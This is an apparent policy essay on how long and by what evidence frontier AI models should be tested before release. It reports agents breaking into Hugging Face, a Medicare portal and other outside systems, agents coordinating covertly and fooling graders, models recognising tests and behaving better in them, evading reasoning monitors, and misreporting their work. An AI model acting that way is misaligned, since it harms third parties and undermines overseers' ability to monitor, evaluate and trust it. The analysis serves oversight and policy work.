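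Shared faults also make failures cluster in time. An average of nine failures an hour could mean none for a month, then thousands in one afternoon when a new kind of email triggers the same fault in every copy that processes it.

The choice of test tasks can matter more than the number of hours of testing. OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. (An agent is a model with tools that let it act, such as a web browser or a command line.) Agents that were supposed to work separately had begun leaving messages for one another on a shared server. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, no model has ever solved 198 of the exercises, and some may be impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the set but 93% of the exercises that agents discussed in their messages.

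A developer that used only solvable exercises would have observed the model for many hours without seeing a problem, but learned little about what it does when it is stuck. Users often give models impossible tasks, usually without knowing the tasks are impossible.

Test conditions can also make a model look worse than it would be in use. In preliminary experiments after the break-in, OpenAI found that its models could be more than a hundred times less likely to compromise outside systems when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products. If that is even roughly right, a model with the same weights can fail at very different rates depending on the instructions and software it runs with.

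### Why an unchanged model can fail late

A model's weights stay the same between updates, so nothing builds up in them the way amiodarone builds up in a patient's lungs. If there is a delay before harm appears, it comes from what happens outside the weights.

Some failures begin only after hours of work on one task, so a thousand copies doing one-hour tasks will never reveal them. OpenAI gave its agents different limits on how much reasoning they could do. Agents with higher limits were more likely to probe the sandbox (the sealed environment meant to contain them) and join the message board. Because OpenAI set the limits, the pattern probably doesn't just reflect that hard tasks take longer. Faster chips can shorten the thinking in a long task, but extra copies can't, and neither can shorten the wait for a customer's reply or a monthly bill.

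Agents also accumulate notes, files and conversation histories. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model regained administrator access using key material and code that earlier agents had left on the shared server. They would have found none of this in a freshly wiped environment. Testers can copy an agent with six months of accumulated files and start a thousand tests from that point, which they can't do with a patient. But someone has to produce those files first, and invented ones may lack whatever would have caused problems.

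Other failures arise only when many agents interact. On 8 July, agents set up a new message board on a server that OpenAI had just rebuilt. Two days later, one of them posted 14 working Hugging Face credentials it had found online. The next day, an agent ran its first command on Hugging Face's machines. If OpenAI had isolated every agent, a thousand copies could have run for 336,000 hours without interacting. More computing does help reveal these failures sooner, because agents answer one another quickly and testers can let thousands of them interact on purpose. Such a test would still leave out human users and other companies' agents.

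Testers cannot try a model with tools that do not exist yet, although they can build imitations of likely ones. Changes in how people use the model may take longest to appear, because users need time to discover what it is good for, to stop checking its work and, in some cases, to learn how to get round its safeguards. Testers can have other models simulate users and try many requests overnight, but these will mostly be requests that somebody thought of. A larger number of real users will find new uses sooner, but this exposes more people to any harm, and users' habits will still take time to form.

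### Models that recognise a test

A test is a good guide to a model's later behaviour only if the model behaves the same way in the test as in real use. Many models can now distinguish tests from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

One sign that a model recognizes a test is that it mentions being tested in the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that such mentions had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) also gives 20.6% for experimental models. But the published summary of Hobbhahn's talk attributes the low starting figure to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another company's model, so the 20.6% is better supported than the size of the rise. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites a larger increase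 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 20% to 80% over its training.

A model can recognise a test without writing that down, so Li and colleagues measured the ability directly. They gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked whether each record came from a test. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family, and those companies have since released more capable models.

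These scores measure what models can do when asked. A model may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested, and the real-use records, which came mostly from public collections, may not resemble any one company's traffic. The results also depended on how the question was worded. GPT-5.4 almost never called one set of programming tasks a test when Li and colleagues asked about the motive behind them, but it usually did when they asked where the tasks came from. Perhaps there isn't always a single answer to whether a model "knows" it is being tested. After one OpenAI training run, researchers also found it hard to say whether the model thought it was in an evaluation, because some of its reasoning was so elaborate.

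There is already evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that this recognition has influenced the results of alignment evaluations. According to Hobbhahn, covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested, and less common when they added it. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the awareness themselves. Recognising a safety test can also make a model look less safe because, as OpenAI notes, the model may wrongly conclude that its testers want it to follow dangerous instructions.

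Running the same test for longer does not correct the error that arises when a model behaves better in tests it recognises. Suppose a model would fail 90 times per million hours in real use, but recognises nine-tenths of its test hours and behaves perfectly in those. In tests it will fail nine times per million hours, so over 336,000 hours the testers should expect about three failures instead of 30. If they test for ten times as long, they will see about 30 failures and can estimate the test failure rate quite precisely, but that rate will still be a tenth of the rate in real use. If the model recognises every test hour, they will see no failures however long they test.

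Observing a model for more days reduces the error due to chance, but not the error that arises when the model recognizes a test and behaves differently. Hobbhahn describes models that search for files with names like "grader.py". If a model can recognize the test from such a file on the first day, it can still do so on the fourteenth.

To reduce the error, testers have to make the test harder to recognise. OpenAI researchers have proposed taking real conversations and having the new model rewrite the last reply. Li and colleagues found that this leaves clues. Even when they replaced the last nine messages, judges could still detect the style of the model that wrote the earlier ones. Testers with access to a model's internal workings can try to suppress its recognition of the test directly, but outside evaluators rarely have that access. The remaining option is to watch the model do real work.

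Models can also mistake real work for a test, as happened in three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. Its staff had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers. Early on it reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but it then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the system clock showed 2026.

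### How long failures went unnoticed

Anthropic did not learn of the earliest of these breaches for about three months. In four incidents from 2025 and 2026, the developer took anywhere from two days to more than twelve weeks to discover what had happened.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer recognised it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy in GPT-4o | Update of 25 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | 2 days |
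| Intrusion at Hugging Face | From 11 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 9 days |
| Access to a Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | 11 August 2026 | 54 days |
| Breaches by Claude models | From April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | At least 12 weeks for the earliest |

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, so it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Results from the company's tests and a small trial with users had looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Users complained almost at once, and the company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. A test for sycophancy might have found the problem in an afternoon, but two more weeks of the same tests would probably have made no difference.

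Users could see that failure on their own screens. In the other three cases, either nobody was looking or the people who looked did not stop the tests.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff had warnings for weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion. Around 26 May an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to the hacking tests, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop them. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the shared server. After rebuilding it, they resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

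When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. OpenAI connected its own agents to the intrusion on 20 July, after an alert about other agents led its staff to stolen credentials that Hugging Face recognised. The account of the earlier warnings comes from OpenAI itself. OpenAI had asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

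OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own past test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic found six runs in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. That is about one run in 23,500, a rate that only a very large number of runs could reveal. Anthropic had made many of those runs well before anyone checked them for this problem. It reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

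OpenAI found the Medicare case in a similar review, also begun after the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. An agent researching Australian spending on medicines asked for some data, was refused, and broke into a government statistics portal. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in, by emailing a mailbox for tips from the public. Officials first looked at the email almost 36 hours later, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government's own systems had not detected the break-in either.

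Two of the four discoveries therefore followed from a third. OpenAI and Anthropic might not have searched their old records until months later if the agents had been less conspicuous at Hugging Face.

A 14-day observation period starting on the day of the Medicare break-in would have ended almost six weeks before OpenAI knew about it. Missed failures make a clean record weaker evidence of safety, just as unrecognised side effects do in a drug trial. If monitoring catches only one failure in ten, the upper bound on the failure rate for the 336,000 hours rises from nine to about 90 per million hours.

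Better monitoring can shorten the gap. OpenAI now has automated systems that check agents' reasoning and actions for signs of trouble. It believes they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but it made that judgement in hindsight, knowing what to look for. A later case is somewhat better evidence. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee that live monitoring had let it notify New South Wales of another unauthorised access within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026).

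Monitoring of this kind works best when models reveal their plans in their reasoning. The agents in the ExploitGym tests did so openly, even when they were trying to fool the automated graders, but a future model may not. The alert of 27 June was of little use because nobody stopped the tests. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

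### How much earlier evidence survives an update

GPT-4o had been in public use for almost a year before an update made it more sycophantic, and by then ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. No observation period before release could produce a record of use that large, yet that record did not show how the updated model would behave.

How much of an earlier record still applies depends on what the developer changed. Suppose it adds a tool that lets the model make payments, and the model uses the tool in a tenth of its work. The 336,000 clean hours provide no evidence about payments, but they still count for the other nine-tenths of the work if the tool affects nothing else. To get the same upper bound for payments, the developer needs another 336,000 hours of payment work. A thousand copies could finish that in 14 days if they did nothing else, but would take 140 days on the normal mixture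 of tasks.

That division is probably too generous, because a tool can change how a model approaches seemingly unrelated tasks. OpenAI trained some of its models to work together through an official messaging tool. It believes they generalised from this and began to improvise their own channels, even in tasks where the tool was switched off.

Retraining is worse because it can change behaviour in any task, so no earlier observation clearly still applies. In one training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI found that agents probed systems outside their task more often as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. Testers who examined an early checkpoint would have seen a safer model, and if they had only counted messages, they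 would have missed the rise in serious cases even in the final model.

Successive models from one company can also react differently to similar situations. Of the three Claude models that reached real systems, the oldest recognised that its target was real and carried on, Mythos 5 considered that its target was real but then rejected the idea, and the newest stopped. Anthropic is cautious about this pattern because each model faced a different exercise. If newer models do behave better, that would be encouraging, but it would also make one model's record a poor guide to how the next will behave.

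A developer can check for changes by giving the old and new versions the same tasks. If the new version shows no new kind of failure in 3,000 varied tasks, the upper bound on the rate of such failures is about one in 1,000 tasks. A test of that size would probably have caught the sycophancy if someone had been scoring for it. It is far too small to show that a bound of nine per million hours still holds for the new version, which would take about as much observation as establishing the bound did the first time.

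After a model is updated, evidence that the old version was dangerous is more useful than evidence that it was safe. If one version can break into a company's network, testers should assume that the next version can too until they have good reason to think otherwise. They learn much less about the next version from the fact that the old one never tried to break in during 336,000 hours. They can still reuse their methods and their list of past failures, as Boeing did with what it knew about faults in its earlier aircraft, and spend the new observation period on whatever has changed.

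## Whether release should require a fixed period, a standard of evidence or stages

A government could control the public release of frontier models by making developers wait a fixed number of days, requiring them to demonstrate a specified finding first, or letting them widen access only in stages. Each rule would catch some problems and miss others, so it helps to apply all three to one imaginary model.

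Suppose this model has three dangerous properties that its developer has not yet discovered:

- It finds flaws in software better than almost any human expert, which helps attackers as well as defenders.
- It oversteps its instructions in one task out of 200, for instance by using a password that nobody told it to use.
- It keeps notes on long projects, and mistakes build up in them. Nothing goes wrong for 40 days, but by day 60 it has ruined the data in one project out of 100.

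### A fixed number of days

A 30-day minimum would give evaluators plenty of time to notice the overstepping, which would happen about five times in the first 1,000 tasks. But if the rule only counted days, the developer could release the model on day 31 without correcting anything. Nobody would see the slow fault, because no project would be old enough to show it. With a 60-day minimum and 1,000 test projects started on the first day, about ten would go wrong before release.

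The best-known American proposals for checking models before release set no minimum observation period. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, proposed a standards body to test frontier models, funded by AI companies and backed by the US government. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, argues that vetting should be mandatory. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in June for a federal agency like the FAA with legal power to block unsafe models. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that by October the company was showing lawmakers a draft bill based on its own policy framework.

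| Proposal | Time before release | What could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Up to 30 days, voluntary at first | Nothing at first; later, failing the body's tests would keep a model off the US market |
| Sexton's mandatory vetting | No number given | A failed review, run by CAISI or by licensed private auditors |
| Anthropic's draft bill | No minimum reported | A federal judge, if the model poses an imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |

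Hassabis's thirty days are a maximum, like those in the June executive order. He told the Los Angeles Times that the scheme "could be ratcheted up" if the danger grew, even to a coordinated slowdown (*DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog*, 2026).

The draft bill is weaker than the comparison with aviation suggests. An aircraft manufacturer must satisfy the FAA that its design is safe before selling it. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge that a model is dangerous, and only danger from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would count. Our imaginary model, which oversteps its instructions in one task out of 200, could still go on sale unless somebody could connect that behavior to a disaster large enough to qualify under the bill.

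Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since started planning a standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that SAFA would support outside testing before release and accredit auditors. In September its planners had not decided whether it would test models itself, and they did not expect Meta or most open-source developers to be in the first round. Hassabis had wanted a body whose tests could eventually become a legal condition of sale, which three companies could not impose on others.

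### The case for a date

A fixed minimum period is attractive mainly because anyone can check whether it has been met. If a law requires 60 days between finalizing a model's weights and releasing it to the public, an inspector only has to compare two dates. A requirement for "adequate testing" is harder to enforce because experts have to judge what is adequate, and they may disagree.

A fixed date is also harder to argue away when money is at stake. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic when OpenAI held back a model in September, as Jackson (2026) notes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. A developer that waits alone may lose customers, but it loses far fewer if all its competitors have to wait as long after finishing a model. OpenAI complained in an essay of 30 November that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow comparable standards,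 according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

The third argument is that defenders need time to fix flaws. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company released in November. The model attacked flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine that had become public between June and August. It ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Someone with such a model could attack people who are a few months late with their updates. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GPT-6.2 Astra also found unknown flaws in widely used systems, and these were still being reported to the manufacturers when the model launched.

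Suppose that defenders repair half of the remaining flaws every 30 days. A 30-day head start would leave half of the flaws unrepaired, and a 90-day head start would leave an eighth. But defenders can repair only the flaws they know about, so a delay gives them a head start only if they can use the model, or receive its findings, before everyone else.

### The objections to a date

The most obvious objection to a fixed period is that the passage of time does not show that a product is safe. In 1937 an American company tested a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance, then shipped 633 crates of it around the country. It contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Another year of the same tests would not have prevented the deaths, because none of them checked for toxicity. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, recounts the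 case.

This is a good reason not to rely on a minimum period alone, but a weaker reason to have no minimum, because some evidence cannot exist until enough time has passed. However skilled or well funded they were, testers could not find the imaginary model's slow fault in week three unless they could produce realistic notes from a six-week project without running one.

A minimum period may also encourage rushed work. It can become a deadline for the evaluators if the developer may release the model as soon as the period ends, whether or not they have finished. Carpenter and his colleagues found more safety problems among drugs that the FDA approved just before its deadlines, although the deadlines may not have caused them.

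Under the American drug law of 1938, a company could start selling a new drug unless the FDA objected within 60 days, which the agency could extend to 180. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed thalidomide for the FDA in 1960, kept it off the market by repeatedly declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the clock each time. Sixty days would not have been enough, because the evidence about birth defects emerged more than a year after the company applied. An AI rule could explicitly let evaluators stop the clock whenever they find something serious or a developer withholds what they need.

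The last objection is that a minimum period delays useful tools, including those defenders need. Restrictions on a model can have a similar effect. OpenAI admits that the stricter limits on GPT-6.2 Astra hinder some legitimate research on software flaws, and that the model is less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. Sexton's answer is to give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access first. That helps the people who run a power grid, but a laboratory that wants the model for medical research still has to wait. Under the optimal-period rule, the best wait for such users gets shorter as the value of a month's use rises.

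### An evidence condition

Under an evidence condition, the regulator might require 95% confidence that a model oversteps its instructions in no more than one task out of 1,000. By the rule of three, the model would have to complete 3,000 varied tasks without overstepping once. The imaginary model would overstep about 15 times in that test, and the developer would have to improve it before release, however long that took. This is a clear advantage over the 30-day rule, which would not require the developer to act on the same result.

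Passing the test might take only a day, so developers have a reason to build a safer model rather than wait for a fixed period to end. But they also have a reason to keep retaking the test. A model that oversteps in one task out of 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a developer tries 20 different checkpoints of that quality, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes, and the developer could release that one without reporting the other 19. The regulator therefore has to fix the test in advance and count every attempt.

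The condition also has to cover the right problem. A test of short tasks would miss the slow fault. The regulator could instead require 300 projects of 60 days each without damage, which would catch the fault about 95% of the time. Because those projects take 60 days, requiring evidence about a slow harm imposes a minimum period even if the law doesn't specify one.

The model's skill at finding software flaws needs another kind of condition, because customers want that skill and no test will make it harmless. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI commits not to release a model with a "High" level of a dangerous ability until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risks. That leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever decides what is sufficient.

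### How far the comparison with drugs holds

*Certified Safe* proposes a scheme it calls approval regulation, under which a company may not sell a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator approves it based on experiments. This is how the FDA regulates drugs and the FAA regulates aircraft. The proposal is closer to the FAA's approach.

Before training a very large model, the developer would need permission and would submit a timetable and an estimate of how the model's abilities will grow. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to meet each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. Agreeing on the experiments beforehand makes it harder for the developer to report only the favourable ones, if it has to report them all.

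The comparison with drugs works in several respects. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so the regulator would have few products to examine, and developers build their models in broadly similar steps. Like drug companies, developers also know far more about their products than anyone else. Requiring experiments before sale forces them to share some of that knowledge.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, who also led the study of FDA deadlines, define approval regulation as a combination of minimum experiments and a government licence. They think a simple copy of it would be a poor fit for frontier AI, for four main reasons.

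The product is harder to define for an AI model than for a medicine. A model's behaviour can change greatly with the instructions and software around it, whereas a tablet contains the same chemicals in every pharmacy. A regulator could approve a model's weights and still know little about the product that a customer builds with them.

The harms of AI are also more uncertain than those of drugs. Before a drug trial, researchers don't know how many patients will have liver damage, but they know to test the liver. Carpenter and Ezell argue that nobody can confidently list AI's possible harms or put probabilities on them. A standard of evidence works best against harms that somebody has already thought of.

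A drug mostly harms the people who take it, so researchers can measure the harm by following trial participants. AI can also harm people who never used the model. A study of a thousand satisfied testers, for example, would miss the people defrauded by letters the model wrote.

Finally, one company may train a model, another connect it to tools, and a third sell the result, so the company that applies for approval may not control what later goes wrong.

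These problems make it risky to treat approval as proof of safety, though evidence still has some value. Carpenter and Ezell think better testing methods and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could reduce some of the problems. The first two problems also count against a fixed period, which gives evaluators more time but doesn't determine what they should test or look for.

### OpenAI's reviews and GPT-6.1 Astra

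OpenAI already applies its own version of an evidence condition. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes three stages. In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests a model in sealed environments without live internet access. In the internal stage, employees use the model for practical work, and in the external stage, customers get it. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next.

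The reviewers look at the model and its safeguards together. During training, when they know least about how the model behaves, they rely mainly on containment and monitoring. As the model gets access to more systems, they need more evidence that it behaves well of its own accord. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases, but gives no minimum time for any stage.

GPT-6.1 Astra failed such a test in September 2026. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October and add it to ChatGPT. It was less lazy than its predecessor, but Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its permissions and telling users what work it had done, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*. A Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger thezvi said the model sometimes continued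 without asking for permission, used outside tools even when that might be unsafe, and was not always honest about what it had done.

This is the best recent example of an evidence condition working. OpenAI found the problem in internal tests before any customer had the model, and the poor result led it to cancel a launch that would have brought in revenue. Under a 30-day rule, OpenAI could have waited through October and then released the same model.

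But OpenAI wrote the test, marked it and decided what counted as a pass. Jackson thinks OpenAI probably made the right decision, but argues that no private company should make it. He points out that the next company may choose differently, especially if it is behind and sees a chance to catch up.

The example also gives little evidence of how OpenAI would treat a fault that customers don't mind. Customers will be annoyed if an assistant exceeds its permissions and misreports its work, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Altman described the decision as normal, saying the model would not have been good for users. A model that served its users well but harmed other people would be a harder test of the company's standards.

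OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after it cancelled GPT-6.1. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the safety report, which rates the model level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That sounds much like one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1. Perhaps the new model was much better than GPT-6.1 and only slightly worse than GPT-6, but outsiders can't tell because OpenAI has not published the pass mark.

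GPT-6.2 Astra showed more awareness of being tested than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading the systems that monitor its reasoning. If models behave better when they recognise a test, and each generation recognises tests more often, a fixed pass mark becomes easier to reach even if behaviour in real use stays the same.

In its November essay, OpenAI proposed that all developers be required to show sufficient safeguards before their models pass each of a series of capability thresholds. This would at least replace each developer's own standard with a shared one. OpenAI wants the condition for the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

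### Release in stages

A staged release is meant to limit the damage from faults that testing misses. Suppose 50 trusted organisations start 1,000 long projects with the imaginary model on day 0. On day 30 the developer lets in customers who start another 50,000 projects, and on day 70 it plans to let in everyone else.

The overstepping would affect the trusted organisations' own systems almost immediately, so some harm is part of the design. The slow fault would ruin about ten of their projects between day 40 and day 60. The second group's projects would not be old enough to fail until day 70. If the developer notices the ten failures and works out the cause by then, it can save about 500 projects in the second group and far more in the third.

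The early users serve the same purpose as the test engine that Boeing and its suppliers had to keep running ahead of every engine in service. This works only if the gap between stages is longer than the time it takes to notice a failure. Thirty days would have been too short in the Medicare case, which OpenAI recognised only after 54 days.

Anthropic tried something like a first stage with Claude Mythos Preview. It announced the model on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Its Project Glasswing programme gave access to large organisations including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. They were to use the model to find and repair flaws before models of similar ability became common.

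Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Mozilla said that one new version of Firefox fixed 271 flaws the model had found. But when Anthropic announced the programme, developers had fixed less than 1% of the flaws the model had discovered. Finding flaws had become much faster than fixing them, which suggests that the right length for this kind of stage depends mostly on how quickly people can make repairs.

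The stage had no fixed length. Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview itself generally available and first wanted to develop safeguards for models of that ability. By 12 June, a little over nine weeks after the announcement, customers were using a newer model, Fable 5. That day the US government issued an export order that in effect cut off access to it worldwide. According to Sexton, another company had found a way round the model's safeguards and told officials. Anthropic had to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

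Two months with trusted partners could not have revealed that weakness, because it was in the safeguards of a later model. Partners who want to protect their own software also have little reason to trick a model into misbehaving. A first stage limited to such users is a poor test of misuse, so it should also include people whose job is to attack the safeguards.

The first stage may also be less secure than it appears, because each additional organisation with access creates more ways for outsiders to get in. Bloomberg reported in April that a small group of unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's contractors. Anthropic said it was investigating.

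The suspension of Fable 5 showed that a government can reverse a release when the developer keeps the weights, but also that doing so without agreed rules can go badly. Sexton complains that officials never explained why they lifted the order or what had changed to make the model safe. He wants any decision to block or release a model to be reversible and time-limited.

### Why open weights allow no second thoughts

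A staged release is safer than immediate full access only because the developer can stop at any stage or return to an earlier one. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses both options at once. Even if it later published a corrected version, people who wanted to use the model for attacks would keep the old copy and could retrain it to remove its refusals.

Publishing the weights to a small group first would not help much, because one leaked copy could supply everyone. A developer that wants to release open weights in stages has to run the model on its own servers first, widen access there, and publish the weights last, after it has learned what it can from use it can still stop.

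Supporters of open models think this overlooks how much defenders gain. TechCentral reports that Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, argues that security comes from broad access, not technical barriers. He is right that a hospital or a small software company can use an open model without waiting for an invitation from Anthropic. But an attacker can use a newly found flaw the same day, while the hospital may need weeks to install the repair. That is a reason to give defenders a head start before publishing, though not necessarily a reason never to publish.

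Hassabis wants his standards to cover every frontier model, open or closed, from any country. He does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers take part. The body could bar a model that failed the standards from American products, but it could not easily stop an American from downloading the weights.

### Danger before release

A fixed period, a standard of evidence and stages may all come too late, because a developer runs a model for weeks or months before applying to release it. The Hugging Face break-in was one incident that rules about public release would not have covered. Another came on 20 September 2026, when an OpenAI model still in training got limited internet access through a mistake in the network settings. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

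Blocking a model's release does not necessarily end its use, either. OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra from the public but said it hoped to keep training the same base model to make later versions of GPT-6. A strict rule on release could increase the danger inside a company if developers responded by keeping their best models for their own staff.

OpenAI accepts much of this. In August it acknowledged that more capable models are also riskier to build and test inside the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Its framework requires safeguards during the development of models that reach the highest level of a dangerous ability, whether or not it plans to release them. Employees can give an internal model access to the wider internet and to the company's code and internal systems, so the move from research to internal use may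 be riskier than some public releases. OpenAI has also built a system, Control Room, that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

A release rule is still useful because some of the millions of customers will want to do harm, while most of the developer's own staff won't. But it would need to be paired with an earlier rule, which could treat internal deployment as the first stage of release and require evidence before it begins. California moved toward this on 18 November, when an expert group advising Governor Newsom recommended mandatory independent testing through training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

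A rule on internal use would be harder to enforce than one on public release. Everyone can see when a company puts a model on sale, but a regulator may not learn that employees have started using one unless somebody inside reports it. *Certified Safe* puts unauthorised deployment, including inside the company, first among the challenges its own scheme would face, and recommends stronger legal protection for whistleblowers.

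## Waiting periods before a new model helps build the next one

Long before customers use a new AI model, the company that made it can use it to help build the next one. The model writes code, runs experiments and suggests better training methods, and the company uses the results to train a more capable model. The new model does the same work faster, so its successor can arrive even sooner.

A waiting period slows this loop at one step. For a set number of days after training ends, nobody may use the new model for research on later ones. The company's staff continue that research with the previous model, but more slowly than they would with the new one.

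### What a single wait costs

Suppose research runs at speed a with the previous model and at speed b with the new one. In w days with the previous model, the company does as much research as it would have done in w × a/b days with the new one. The wait therefore sets it back by

w × (1 − a/b)

days. If the new model makes research 50% faster, a 60-day wait costs 20 days. If it makes research ten times as fast, the same wait costs 54 days. A wait is therefore a mild inconvenience while each model is a small improvement on the last, and close to a full stop when one is a huge leap.

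For now, a waiting period would probably cause only a mild delay. METR spent 12 August to 29 October 2026 inside Anthropic and reported its findings on 5 November. According to Tech Trenches, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were gaining ability on well-specified tasks at roughly double the earlier rate, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. About 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. If so, Anthropic would still progress at about 1.2 times the earlier rate without AI, and 60 days without it would set the company back by 24 days. A 60-day waiting period would cause a shorter delay, because the company could still use its previous model.

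These numbers are uncertain. METR called the evidence it got from staff very hard to interpret, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### Amodei's 60 to 90 days

*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes an essay of 30 November in which Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end is work that AI companies have given to models for years, such as making the calculations on their chips more efficient or writing code that filters data. At the other end, a model would build its successor, which would build its own, with no person intervening or understanding the work. Amodei thinks this may soon become possible and that any company would be unwise to do it.

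He proposes to draw a line between these extremes with an initial legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. During that time, nobody could use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make future ones more capable. He compares the wait to the control rods that keep a nuclear chain reaction from running away. It would also give people time to study a new model before it helps build the next, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a collection of news and hostile reactions to the essay.

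Anthropic's trial lasts 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants the law to require. He calls it an experiment and a "first small step", and argues that even a short delay keeps a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next model by six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous collection of text and other data. This one-time delay postpones the creation of a model, whereas the 14-day rule applies to every model and keeps it out of research after it is finished.

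Amodei says that no safety incident prompted the delay. The Straits Times reports that the delay let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and that they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, so the delay's length depends partly on evidence, though Anthropic alone decides whether that evidence is sufficient. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors in October.

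### Filing a fingerprint with an auditor

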